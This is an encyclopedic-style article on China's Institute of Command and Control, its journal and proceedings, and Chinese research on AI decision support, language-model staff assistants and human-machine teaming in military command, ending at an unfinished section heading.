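# The Journal of Command and Control and other publications of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control

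## The society, its journal and its proceedings

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (中国指挥与控制学会, CICC) is a national learned society. It publishes the Chinese-language *Journal of Command and Control* (指挥与控制学报). It also edits the English proceedings of a yearly conference, and the academic publisher Springer publishes them. Subjects include software that helps a commander choose between plans, drone swarms, air traffic control and emergency management. Foreign researchers read this literature for signs of how Chinese military engineers think about artificial intelligence.

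Command and control (C2) means gathering information, deciding, giving orders and supervising how people carry them out. Both fire chiefs and generals do it. *中国首部《指挥与控制学科发展报告》发布* (2016), a Nanjing University notice on the launch of the society's first report on its discipline, gives CICC's definition, which follows the same sequence: collect intelligence, process it, analyse and decide, draft and transmit instructions, then monitor their execution from start to finish. The definition applies to "collective social activities" in general and does not mention war.

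The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the Party's Central Military Commission. Its planners divide modernization into successive stages of mechanization, which added engines and armour; informatization, which added sensors and digital networks; and intelligentization (智能化), which means building AI into the force. The Chinese word for "intelligent" (智能) has a much broader meaning. CICC's conference topics include intelligent air traffic control and intelligent logistics, so the word in a paper's title is weak evidence that the paper is related to the PLA.

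### A learned society under Party leadership

CICC was founded on 16 September 2012. This date and most of the figures below on its size come from the publisher's description of the 2025 conference volume, as reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks. The description reads like the society's own account, and it presents CICC as the only national-level academic society for command and control in China. On 23 September 2025 CICC had 14,000 individual members (surely a rounded figure), 229 institutional members and a council of 146. Its 57 branches consisted of 47 technical committees and 10 working committees.

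The legal status of the society's branches matters when tracing a statement back to the society. Under the rules of the China Association for Science and Technology (中国科协, CAST), the umbrella body for such societies, a branch has no separate legal personality. It cannot write its own charter and may act only within what the parent society authorizes. The parent is legally liable for the branch.

In China a national learned society (全国学会) is a registered social organization devoted to a scientific discipline or to spreading science to the public. CAST's general rules for these societies, *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), require them to serve people who work in science and technology, serve innovation, raise public scientific literacy, and serve scientific decision-making by the Party and the government. They must also work under Party leadership and uphold the authority of the Party's Central Committee.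 Their conferences, prizes, newsletters and journals are much like those of a Western engineering association, but they don't have the same independence.

CICC is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and led directly by CAST; it is not an organ of the PLA. It can nominate candidates for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and in 2018 the ministry rated it 4A, the second-highest of five grades for social organizations. None of this gives it authority to command troops or issue doctrine. The safe starting assumption is that the views in a journal article belong to the people who signed it.

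The separation is a legal one, but people often cross it. On 6 July 2016 CICC, though registered with a civilian ministry, hosted a forum in Beijing on intelligent command and control. CAST was the guiding body, and the theme was frontier technology for intelligent drone combat. Huang Changqiang, a professor at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, gave a talk on autonomous combat aircraft with a pun in its title, from "Alpha Dog" (阿法狗, a Chinese nickname for the Go-playing program AlphaGo) to "Alpha Eagle". Two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology also spoke.

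### The 2014–2015 report on the discipline

The *2014–2015 Report on the Development of the Command and Control Discipline* was launched at the same event. CICC wrote it, and China Science and Technology Press had published it that April. The account below is based on two news stories reprinted by Nanjing University, one from China News Service and one from People's Daily Online, not on the report itself.

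The report's central claim is that the field is 军民共用, shared by military and civilian users. Its civilian examples are disaster relief, firefighting, traffic management, air traffic control, production scheduling and public administration. The launch took place during severe floods in southern China, and the experts spent a good part of it discussing emergency warning. They judged that some Chinese techniques for monitoring a single hazard were close to the best in the world, but that work on warning across several hazards at once had barely started.

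The report also used China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main Chinese index of academic papers, to identify what researchers in the field wrote about between 2010 and 2015. Simulation and modelling was the most common topic, and most of the modelling concerned military subjects. Cyberspace had dropped out of the top ten. Postgraduate students favoured information fusion (combining data from several sensors into one picture), genetic algorithms and drones. These findings are ten years old and predate large language models.

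Zhou Xianzhong, the Nanjing University professor who was deputy head of the drafting panel, said at the launch that many of China's C2 researchers come from military academies and from institutes with military backgrounds. The field has many cutting-edge technologies, Zhou said, "but they come from the military and are therefore classified." Zhou also complained that theoretical work was less innovative than in other countries, and that many theories had yet to reach a working programme. If Zhou was right, the open literature leaves out some of the field's best engineering and includes a fair amount of theory that nobody has built. This was one insider's opinion at a press conference, but Zhou had little reason to disparage the field.

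### The *Journal of Command and Control*

The journal's ISSN is 2096-0204. Volume 10 belongs to 2024, which puts volume 1 in 2015. The 2024 volume had at least six issues, which suggests publication every two months, but it is unclear whether the journal came out as often in its early years. In 2023, the page numbers had passed 500 by the fifth issue.

The journal's founding editor-in-chief was Fei-Yue Wang, an engineer at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society (2025) dates Wang's editorship from 2015 to 2021. An older biography from the same society lists Wang as editor-in-chief "since 2013", two years before the first volume, perhaps because it counts the time spent setting up the journal.

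Wang came to the journal from civilian research, having taken a doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State in 1990, taught at the University of Arizona and later edited two international periodicals on intelligent transport. Wang is best known for a research programme called parallel systems, which involves running an artificial model beside a real system, experimenting on the model and using the results to steer the real system. The method applies equally to road networks and military headquarters. The idea also appears in the conference's topic lists, as "CPS Parallel Management and Control" in 2023 (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under networked computer control) and "Digital Twins and Parallel Systems" in 2025.

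The journal's publisher, review process, access terms and editorship since 2021 remain unconfirmed. Outsiders can read only the abstracts of many of its articles. There is no reliable count of its authors by institution. Zhou's remark about military academies suggests that PLA institutions probably supply a good share of them, but Zhou was describing the whole field, not this journal.

The journal's standing is also hard to judge from outside. The Chinese Association of Automation (中国自动化学会, 2022) sorted more than 300 Chinese and foreign titles into three classes in its list of recommended journals. The *Journal of Command and Control* is in none of them, even though Wang had been the association's vice president and secretary general for ten years. The similarly named *Command Control & Simulation* is in the third class. An automation society's list is not a definitive assessment of military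 research, and new journals often wait years for recognition. Still, the journal's absence is a reason to be careful about describing it as China's leading one in the field.

### The English proceedings

Foreign readers who don't read Chinese mostly know CICC through the China Conference on Command and Control, whose papers Springer publishes in its series *Lecture Notes in Electrical Engineering*, with CICC as editor. *Proceedings of 2023 11th China Conference on Command and Control* (2024) is a typical volume, with 66 peer-reviewed papers on 740 pages from a two-day meeting in Beijing in October 2023, according to Springer's page. The size varies: the 2022 volume had 932 pages, and a library entry for *Proceedings of 2023 11th China Conference on Command and Control* (2024) lists the following year's proceedings as a set of two volumes.

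The thirteenth conference met in Beijing on 15–17 May 2025. *Proceedings of 2025 13th China Conference on Command and Control* has 748 pages in the electronic edition. A shop lists the institute's hardcover at 725 pages, possibly because the seller entered a provisional figure. The book came out in late January and February 2026, so work from the May meeting took eight or nine months to reach readers, a long time in a field that depends on AI models.

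The publisher's long list of topics for 2025 includes the theory of military command, multi-domain command and control, special operations against terrorism and "Smart Barracks System Management", as well as smart cities, supply chains and air traffic control. The book's keywords are narrower and more military, and include unmanned systems, cyberspace security and C4ISR, the American military abbreviation for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. *Preliminary analysis of the structure of land unmanned combat systems* is one of the plainly military papers. Its abstract takes as a guide "mosaic warfare", an American idea in which commanders combine and recombine many small, cheap units. The list of topics shows only what the organizers would welcome, so someone would have to go through the other papers one at a time to count how many are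 military.

The 2025 list includes "GPT Technology" and "Big Model Theory", neither of which was in the 2023 list. "Big model" is the literal English for 大模型, the usual Chinese term for large AI models. "Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control" in the 2023 list became "Cluster Intelligence and Cooperative Control" in 2025, almost certainly a different translation of the same Chinese phrase. Yearly counts of "swarm" in the English proceedings may therefore show a decline that is due only to the change in translation.

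### Three journals with similar names

Translation causes more confusion about the journal, because careless English translations shorten the names of at least three other Chinese periodicals to "command and control". Different organizations run them, and none belongs to CICC.

| Usual English title | Chinese title | ISSN | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Command and Control* | 指挥与控制学报 | 2096-0204 | CICC |
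| *Command Control & Simulation* | 指挥控制与仿真 | 1673-3819 | Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, part of a state shipbuilding group |
| *Fire Control & Command Control* | 火力与指挥控制 | 1002-0640 | A research society for fire control and command control, with a specialist information network |
| *Command Information System and Technology* | 指挥信息系统与技术 | 1674-909X | 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company |

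The journal database Oriprobe lists the shipbuilding group's institute as the organizer of *Command Control & Simulation* and the journal's own editorial office as its publisher. The journal took its present name in 2006 because it was shorter and more memorable. For *Fire Control & Command Control*, Oriprobe lists the research society as organizer and, again, an editorial office as publisher. The society's name is also easy to confuse with CICC's.

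The English description in the same entry contains the machine translation errors "armed forces accused" and "main allegations". Chinese writers shorten 指挥控制 (command and control) to 指控, which is also the everyday word for accusing someone. A reader who knows the abbreviation can work out the intended meaning, but software that sorts articles by English keywords will miss the reference to command and control.

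Wrong attributions can have more ordinary causes. Huang Yingxin's article "Establishment of Command and Control Discipline" appeared in the sixth issue of *Fire Control & Command Control* for 2015, according to Oriprobe's contents list. A researcher who finds it in a bibliography under a shortened journal name will probably credit it to CICC, because the title fits the society's mission and the society's own journal began that year.

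Misattributing a more recent article could mislead analysts more seriously. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote about how AI and command and control shape each other, and their abstract presents the conclusions as help for military personnel. They list the PLA's Army Engineering University and a numbered PLA unit in Heilongjiang province as their affiliations. The article appeared in *Command Control & Simulation*, which Chinese reference lists sometimes render as *Command and Control & Simulation*. If a citation also dropped "& Simulation", the article would appear to come from CICC's journal. An analyst would then have what looks like proof that serving soldiers use the learned society's journal to advise the force, which may well be true but which this article does not show.

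The ISSN is the best way to tell the two journals apart. Many Chinese journals include it in each article's digital identifier, followed by the year, the issue and a page or article number. The identifier of an article in CICC's journal therefore contains 2096-0204, and that of the article by Zhang and colleagues contains 1673-3819. If a citation has no identifier, the volume number often shows which journal is meant, because *Command Control & Simulation* has passed volume 45 and CICC's journal was only at volume 10 in 2024.

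## Decision support for commanders

Intelligent decision support is software that assesses a situation, or proposes and compares plans, while a human commander decides. Suppose a flood cuts the road that a relief column needs. A digital map that marks the break only shows information. A program that finds three other routes, estimates the travel time for each and ranks them gives decision support. If the program then orders the column onto one of them without human approval, it is no longer supporting a decision but making the decision itself. The next section discusses who should make the final decision.

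*决策支持系统及其最新发展* ("Decision support systems and their latest development"), an older introduction by Wang Ying of Peking University, distinguishes decision support from management information systems, which collect, store and process an organization's data. In its account, management information systems organize information only superficially and solve only structured problems, meaning those with a known procedure. A commander's hardest problems are unstructured, because there is no known procedure for working out what an enemy intends.

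The *Journal of Command and Control* has carried articles on decision support for commanders since at least its second volume. Three papers published elsewhere cite six of these articles: *Analysis and Inspiration to Intelligent Command and Control* (Li, 2018), *Research on digital twin for command and control system* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Their reference lists give the articles' authors, titles and page numbers, but not their methods or results.

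| Year and issue | Authors | Subject, going by the title | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2(1) | Hu Xiaofeng and Rong Ming | Lessons of the US Deep Green programme for operational support systems | Li |
| 2016, 2(3) | Jin Xin | Lessons of Deep Green and AlphaGo for intelligent C2 | Li |
| 2019, 5(4) | Yang Dongsheng and Zhang Weiming | The "PREA loop" and parallel intelligence | Chen and colleagues |
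| 2022, 8(3) | Cao Jianping, Wang Xiao, He Dengchao and others | A parallel battlefield intelligence system | Chen and colleagues |
| 2023, 9(5) | Zheng Shaoqiu, Han Libin, Wang Jing and others | Military big data: concept, challenges and practice | Qiu and colleagues |
| 2024, 10(6) | Zhang Hongguang, Yang Lin, Yang Xiongjun and others | Decision aids built on large AI models | Qiu and colleagues |

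The titles don't show whether a paper describes a system that was built, a simulation or only a proposal. Related papers in neighbouring journals, some by the same people, explain more about how the ideas work.

### Deep Green and AlphaGo

Deep Green was a project of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to develop software for US Army and Marine Corps commanders and their staffs. *Beyond Chess* (2008), an account by USC's Information Sciences Institute of its own $5.9 million share of the work, says the system would alternate between planning ahead and adjusting the plan in progress, so that a commander had options ready before needing them. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* says the software would track the possible outcomes of an operation, help officers notice when a plan was failing and prompt them to decide at key moments.

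Chinese military engineers were studying the American Deep Green programme before CICC's journal existed. Zhou, Huang and Huang (2013), of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, examined it in *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control*. Their abstract identifies the innovation as placing simulation inside the command system to support an operation already under way. Staffs more often use simulation beforehand, for planning or training. The paper does not report a Chinese equivalent.

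*Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system* (Guo, He et al., 2016) lists Hu Xiaofeng, one of the journal's early authors, as a co-author at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains senior officers. Hu co-wrote an article on a simulation environment for strategic decision training in 2000, and so had already worked on simulation before taking an interest in Deep Green.

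Hu and Rong's title mentions only Deep Green. Jin Xin's title, two issues later, mentions both Deep Green and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Hu also co-wrote an article for *Command Information System and Technology* that year with both names in its title. Guo and colleagues' paper, submitted at the end of June, lists deep learning, threat evaluation and situation judgement among its keywords.

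A simulation can only look ahead from a description of the present, and somebody has to judge what the present situation is. AlphaGo was a sign that a neural network might learn that judgement from examples. *Military Intelligent Decision Support Systems Based on Deep Learning* (Zhang and Cao, 2018), a review and proposal also from the National Defense University, makes this case in its abstract, on the grounds that deep learning has a strong ability to extract features from data.

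Go is a poor guide to war because a commander sees only part of the field, through reports that may be wrong, and the enemy can do things that no set of rules covers. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change and every game has a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result.

Computer wargames are the usual answer to this objection. *From Chess to Warfighting* (Hsieh, 2021), a paper from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, argues that researchers must show that AI can gain the upper hand in a wargame before it can contribute to military decisions. That seems a sensible minimum, but it is a weak guarantee because people write the rules of a wargame too, and a program may win by exploiting mistakes in those rules.

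Researchers have since tried using language models in wargames. *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Self generated wargame AI* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from Nanjing University, describes a two-layer planning system that has a language model at its centre and gives its orders in ordinary language. In simulated games, the system clearly outperformed AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and its decisions were easier to understand. One co-author, Zhou Xianzhong, had complained in 2016 that too much Chinese C2 theory never reached a working programme.

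The abstract also reports that the system's intelligence depended closely on the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. A decision aid whose plans change with the wording of a request is hard to trust, and tired officers will not word their requests as carefully as the researchers did.

### The ACP method

The journal's founding editor, Fei-Yue Wang, was also drawn to AlphaGo. The essay *从AlphaGo到平行智能* (2016) ("From AlphaGo to parallel intelligence") joined the Go match to Wang's own research programme, parallel systems. The method behind that programme is called ACP, after its three steps: artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution. Wang (2013), in *Parallel Control*, sets them out in the abstract. Cao Jianping and colleagues' 2022 article applies ACP to battlefield intelligence, so a simplified example from that field, invented here and not theirs,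 may help:

1. *Artificial system.* Engineers build a model of the terrain, the sensors and the forces on both sides, including rules for how each side tends to behave.
2. *Computational experiment.* They run the model many times under different assumptions. In some runs an enemy column takes the northern road, and in others it waits in a forest.
3. *Parallel execution.* The two assumptions predict different traffic at a certain bridge, so the staff send a drone to look at the bridge. The drone's report corrects the model, and the cycle starts again.

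Wang presents the method as extending feedback control to complex systems. A thermostat uses feedback control when it compares the temperature with a target and adjusts the heating.

A parallel system is similar to a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a physical object, updated with data from that object. According to Chen and colleagues, a digital twin should look and behave like its original, while a parallel system only has to explain how a complex system behaves, and its parts need not match the real ones one for one.

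The looser standard suits war better because nobody can measure an enemy's plans the way an engineer can measure every blade in a jet engine. It also makes the model harder to check. A mismatch between a digital twin and its engine means that something is wrong with one of them, whereas a mismatch between a parallel system and a battle may come from an error or from a simplification that the designers accepted from the start.

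Chen and colleagues write about digital twins of command systems. Their corresponding author, Zheng Shaoqiu, wrote on military big data for CICC's journal in 2023. According to their abstract, a command system is difficult to copy because it consists mainly of software and mixes people with machines. They propose a maturity model (a series of development stages) and list technologies to work on. The unsolved problems they identify include the reliability of the twin and the initiative of the people in the system. The paper is a research plan, and the abstract reports no finished twin.

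Wang's background was civilian, but his method also had a base inside the PLA. *Control 5.0* (Wang, 2016) lists his affiliations as the Institute of Automation and a centre for computational experiments and parallel systems at the National University of Defense Technology. *Where does AlphaGo go* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists the same centre. Parallel systems were therefore not a purely civilian idea that the military later borrowed.

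The work continues in *Parallel unmanned command and control system based on PREA loop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Wang and four researchers from a laboratory for information systems engineering. PREA stands for planning, readiness, execution and assessment. Chinese authors use it for campaigns and strategy, and keep the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) for tactics. Yang and Zhang had combined PREA with parallel intelligence in CICC's journal six years earlier, so the journal's vocabulary does appear in later work elsewhere. This shared vocabulary is weaker than evidence of a working system, and neither Wang's 2013 abstract nor that of Chen and colleagues mentions a trial with a military unit.

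### Scarce data and false answers

All of these methods need data, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. The title of Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions the "development challenges" of military big data but does not name any. Cui, Gao and colleagues describe some in *Aiwu Large Model+* (2024), a full article in the *Journal of Data Acquisition and Processing*. They write that military data are highly classified and have to be exact about time and place, whereas most general AI relies on probability. They also admit that they had little training data and that it was of poor quality.

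Developers with the right clearance can get secret data, but records of rare events may not exist. One response is to invent the missing cases. *Intelligent simulation and decision support for abnormal carrier-based aircraft takeoff and landing* does this for accidents on aircraft carriers, which are too rare for deck commanders to learn much from experience. A language model with a library of reference material suggests how an emergency might develop. A second model, acting as the commander, chooses among the suggestions and discards implausible ones. The process repeats until the emergency is over.

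The abstract reports that the method produced complete cases, but it mentions no comparison with real accidents that would show whether they were realistic. If the language model's cases misrepresent how a landing fails, commanders who train on them will learn the same errors.

Language models also state falsehoods fluently, a problem researchers call hallucination. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) considered this problem too serious for existing models to be applied directly to military open-source intelligence. The team came from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University of China and the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to further train Meta's LLaMA-13B, calling the resulting model ChatBIT.

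ChatBIT beat a comparable model, Vicuna-13B, on every measure reported in the abstract. But the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. "The bridge is intact" and "the bridge is not intact" share nearly all their words, though they contradict each other. The scores therefore show that ChatBIT's answers were closer in wording to the reference answers, but are little evidence of whether it hallucinated less.

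Zhang Hongguang and colleagues brought the topic of large models into CICC's own journal at the end of the same year. The English title of their article includes the phrase "typical implementation", which suggests a finished system, but the Chinese word is 应用, "application", which could equally mean a proposed use. Other writers at the time were both excited and worried. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* concludes in its abstract that such tools could bring command systems huge gains in intelligence capability, but that their limitations could lead to catastrophe.

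### A language model for command staff

The system of Qiu and colleagues is a good worked example because the full paper on an earlier prototype from the same group is openly available. Qiu Xinyuan, Cui Xiaolong and Zhang Min co-wrote both papers. The earlier paper comes from the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, separate from the PLA.

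The prototype, "Aiwu", is a virtual staff officer that takes spoken orders. Cui and colleagues tested it on one case, an earthquake. An officer described the task aloud and the software transcribed the speech. A language model picked out the task, the people and the place, and a human confirmed them. Smaller specialized programs then looked up nearby rescue units and planned a route, and the language model wrote up the results as a march plan.

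This division of labour is a reasonable way to reduce false outputs, because the locations come from a database and the route from a route planner rather than from the language model.

The language model was GLM-6B, a small Chinese model that runs on two graphics cards in a closed network. The team compared six models and rated them all "usable" for picking out names and places and good enough "for reference" at writing plans, though they marked down LLaMA-7B for its weak Chinese. These ratings gave no strong reason to prefer GLM-6B, and the team chose it for its cost, Chinese ownership and ability to work offline. The team concedes that the model has a weak memory and that leading questions easily mislead it. Online services often gave different answers to the same question, and their filters blocked direct military questions.

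Aiwu is a working prototype that has been demonstrated once. Cui and colleagues say that its performance basically met expectations, but they give no error rate and no comparison with human staff.

Qiu and colleagues aim to do more with the same approach. This account is based on their abstract, two tables and reference list. They connect language models to a "data middle platform", a shared layer that gathers data from separate systems and supplies it to the software that needs it. They use the models to turn reports from several sources into uniform event records, build networks of linked facts, draft plans, and extract positions for a situation map.

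The paper's sample exchange with its model, C2-LLM, consists of one question. How many steps does a commander usually go through in reaching a decision (定下决心)? The model lists five:

1. analyse the opponent's situation
2. judge the overall situation, including the threat from each side
3. draw up an operational plan
4. determine the decision
5. carry out the decision

The answer is fluent and sounds like a staff manual, but it is a little muddled because the fourth step restates the question and the fifth comes after the decision has been made. More importantly, the question is about doctrine, and a cadet could answer it from a textbook. It includes no enemy, terrain, deadline or contradictory reports, so a good answer would show that the model had learned the vocabulary of command but very little about whether it could help a commander.

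The paper's comparison with older methods is more informative, partly because it is candid. It describes older, rule-based ways of building fact networks as highly accurate and low-cost, and says the new method may produce redundant or conflicting facts. For drafting plans, it reports no earlier model that could handle unstructured problems, since staff mostly write plans by hand, and the table cells for the old approach's strengths and weaknesses contain only dashes. The new method quickly produces several plans in a standard format, but they may contain false facts and their executability is "limited".

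That last admission is serious, because a plan that troops can't carry out is of little use however well it reads. Qiu and colleagues write in their abstract that a demonstration on a "task platform" proved the method effective, but they give no figures there. In a stronger test, the software and experienced staff officers would plan for the same situation, and commanders would grade the plans without knowing who wrote which. The testers would also count the false statements in each plan.

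The journal received the paper in November 2024 and published it in spring 2026. Language models improved greatly in between, so the paper's list of weaknesses is a poor guide to what a current model would get wrong. The test also lacks a comparison with human planners, a flaw that a better model would not fix.

### Checking a plan before anyone follows it

Other Chinese engineers want software to check a language model's proposals before a person sees them. *Key technologies and prospects of large models for decision support* proposes a loop for aircraft carrier decks in which the model generates a plan, other programs check it, the system filters out bad options and a final step confirms the choice. The checks include a rule engine, collision detection and simulation, which would catch a plan that parked two aircraft in the same space or broke a safety distance.

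This could work well on a flight deck, which has a known layout and written procedures. It would help less with planning an attack. Software can check whether a column has enough fuel to reach a town, but no rule engine covers how the enemy will respond. The objection to AlphaGo also applies here, because the method is strongest where people can write down the rules.

Older techniques have similar limits. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recommending operational plans. Traditional scoring methods are simple and transparent, but they depend heavily on expert judgement and suit static problems with a fixed list of candidate plans. Search methods are fast and widely applicable but handle uncertainty poorly.

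Jin and Bao (2026) argue in the abstract of *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* that traditional ways of analysing test data work poorly for military AI. They propose analysing the data with large language models, whose output would itself need checking, and with causal inference (statistical methods for separating causes from coincidences).

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the command and control*, the 2024 article by Zhang, Yu and colleagues in *Command Control & Simulation*, goes further, arguing in its abstract that AI's effects on command are hard to observe and measure outside wartime. This is probably true of the effects that matter most, such as whether a commander makes better decisions under fire. An exercise could still measure how long a staff takes to produce a plan with and without the software, and how many errors each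 plan contains, but Cui and colleagues' article reports neither.

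## Human-machine teaming, autonomy and algorithmic warfare

When software drafts a plan and a commander makes the choice, a human is in charge only if the commander examines the plan. Chinese authors write about this problem under three headings, which they often conflate.

In human-machine teaming, people and machines each do part of a task and adjust to each other. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions without a human instruction for each one. Algorithmic warfare (算法战) is the idea that the side with better algorithms for sensing, deciding and coordinating gains the advantage. A system can be autonomous without being part of a team, like a survey robot that soldiers switch on and leave. Teaming also doesn't require autonomy, since a medic can sort casualties together with a program that can't act alone.

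A commander's software might propose a new plan every minute, and the commander might approve forty in a row after a few seconds on each. If the commander would have approved a bad plan just as quickly, the software is making the choice, even though its autonomy looks low because every plan waits for a human instruction. An exercise could test this by including a flawed plan among the forty. Such an arrangement fails as human-machine teaming because the commander contributes nothing to the plans. A believer in algorithmic warfare might still call it a success if the commander made forty decisions while the enemy made ten.

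American writers disagree about the same problem. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call the usual American answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that a request for approval of a particular strike comes far too late in the process. If they are right, people have to exert their influence earlier, when they set the goals and limits for the software's planning.

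### Dividing the work

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review in a Chinese electronics journal, distinguishes between human-led, machine-led and joint decisions. The forty approvals appear human-led but are in effect machine-led.

CICC's 2023 proceedings mostly favour deciding together. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Command and Control and Its Envisioned Future Typical Modes*, propose four ways for people and machines to share command, according to their abstract:

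- building a picture of the situation in parallel
- making command decisions in an "integrated" way
- controlling and coordinating forces through "symbiotic" interaction
- evaluating combat by running virtual and real versions side by side, much as parallel systems do

The wording is consistent with human-machine teaming, but "integrated" and "symbiotic" mean only that both the commander and the software take part. The abstract does not specify whose decision prevails when they disagree. The paper lists the technologies that such systems would need but does not test any such system.

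Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Battlefield*, are more definite about who is in charge. Their design, from Beihang University in Beijing, makes an individual soldier the "command core" of several modular unmanned units, which do the fighting. Augmented reality shows the soldier a virtual version of the battlefield. In the abstract, they predict fewer casualties and greater effectiveness, but they describe a concept and report no trial.

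The design needs autonomy as well as teaming, because one person cannot direct every movement of several machines. It also includes software that detects when the soldier is tired. That would help a little, since exhausted people check plans less, but a well-rested commander will also stop checking if the plans come fast enough.

The journal's own contribution, *面向认知的指挥控制系统界面设计方法* ("A cognition-oriented interface design method for command and control systems"; Xiao, Li and Liu, 2024), is less ambitious and perhaps more useful. Xiao, Li and Liu are affiliated with two numbered PLA units and the Rocket Force University of Engineering. Their abstract summarizes the cognitive problems typical of current command interfaces, analyses the causes and sets out a framework for every stage of design, but mentions no experiment with officers.

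Interfaces matter a great deal to the commander with forty plans. A large approval button and a confidence score of 94% encourage quick approval. If the screen instead shows the one assumption on which the plan depends, such as a bridge still standing, the commander can check it in ten seconds. People inside the PLA are also openly describing ways in which existing interfaces suit their users poorly.

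### The PREA loop

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) suits a pilot in a dogfight better than a headquarters that spends weeks preparing and has hundreds of units to coordinate. *海上联合战役指挥与控制过程模型构建研究* ("Research on a process model for command and control of joint maritime campaigns"), an article published outside CICC's journal, makes this objection in its abstract. It proposes combining a variant of the OODA loop with PREA, which has separate planning and readiness stages for preparation and an assessment stage, before the next round of planning, to determine whether the operation achieved its purpose.

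PREA is sometimes presented as the successor to OODA, but Chinese authors usually keep both. The clearest example is *基于平行与边缘指控的指挥信息系统概念框架设计* ("Conceptual framework for a command information system based on parallel and edge command and control"), also from outside the journal. It borrows its architecture from Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing app. The abstract describes three parts:

1. A headquarters system built on PREA works out what a mission requires and issues a list of tasks.
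2. A shared platform keeps track of forces from all the services and recommends suitable ones, as Didi recommends a nearby car.
3. Systems built on OODA, close to the action, interpret the tasks and assemble a temporary organization from the recommended forces.

This is a helpful picture of how slow and fast decisions could fit together. The comparison with Didi also exposes a weakness, because drivers' phones report accurate positions and nobody is trying to jam them, whereas a military platform would have to recommend forces when some of its information was missing or false.

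In 2024, CICC's journal published its own combination of the two loops in *面向跨域联合作战的平行指挥控制与管理新范式* (roughly, "Parallel command and management in joint operations across domains"), by Li Qiang, Ju Zhuoya and colleagues. Their listed affiliations are two PLA units, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Jinan University in Guangzhou. The seven authors include Fei-Yue Wang and Yang Dongsheng, who had linked PREA to parallel intelligence in the journal in 2019.

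The abstract proposes software that would assist commanders throughout an operation, adapting its support to the level of command and to the individual, to reduce their mental burden and make decisions less complex. It describes the machine as extending the commander's brain, which fits teaming and gives the machine no authority of its own. The abstract presents a framework and reports no trial.

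Mental burden would be a bad measure of whether such a system works, because a commander who approves forty plans without reading them has a very light burden. An evaluation would also have to count how many bad plans the commander caught.

### Mosaic warfare and autonomy

Li Qiang and colleagues present their framework as a response to "mosaic warfare", which they attribute to a "strong enemy" (强敌), a phrase Chinese military writers commonly use for the United States. DARPA, the agency behind Deep Green, promoted mosaic warfare in the late 2010s. The name comes from a comparison with a jigsaw puzzle, in which every piece has one place and losing a piece leaves a hole. A conventional force resembles a jigsaw when it relies on a few expensive ships or aircraft that each do many jobs. A mosaic has many small, simple tiles, so the picture survives the loss of several. In a mosaic force, one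 cheap unit might observe and another relay messages, and commanders could regroup them as the situation changed.

Ten distinct units can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, before anyone considers what each group should do. No staff can compare that many arrangements by hand, so regrouping requires software to select a few. A commander in a hurry then sees only the selected options and may not have time to examine even those.

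Li Qiang and colleagues treat mosaic warfare as a threat, but Yu Bo, Tan Huachun and three co-authors at the Beijing Institute of Technology take it as a model. In the abstract of *Preliminary analysis of the structure of land unmanned combat systems*, published in CICC's 2025 proceedings, they argue that traditional land forces have suffered heavy losses and struggled to seize territory in the war between Russia and Ukraine, so future land forces should move towards unmanned systems that divide up functions, spread out and cost less. They use what they call a systematic structural design approach to work out an architecture for such a force. The abstract does not mention a simulation or field test.

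Heavy losses in Ukraine support this argument's claim that traditional forces are vulnerable, but not its claim that unmanned forces could take and hold ground.

The paper's wording comes closest to autonomy, since the abstract pairs unmanned systems with artificial intelligence and never mentions a commander. However, "unmanned" only means that nobody is on board. An unmanned vehicle that a soldier steers by remote control has almost no autonomy.

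Li Xuesong, Li Qingwei and colleagues applied the PREA loop to unmanned forces in 2025. They argue in their abstract that unmanned combat is so dynamic, complex and uncertain that traditional command systems struggle to cope with it. That is a reason to redesign the command system, but it could also become a reason to let machines act with less supervision. The paper could therefore be clearer about which decisions a person must still make.

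CICC has begun to write its own requirements. On 29 September 2025 it issued T/CICC 02002—2025, a standard for how unmanned systems perceive, decide and act together, effective the same day. Autonomy is the first item under the standard's general requirements. Because CICC issued the standard in its own name, it is better evidence of CICC's priorities than any signed article. The heading alone doesn't show how much autonomy CICC wants, because a requirement could just as well set a maximum as a minimum.

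### From Project Maven to 算法战

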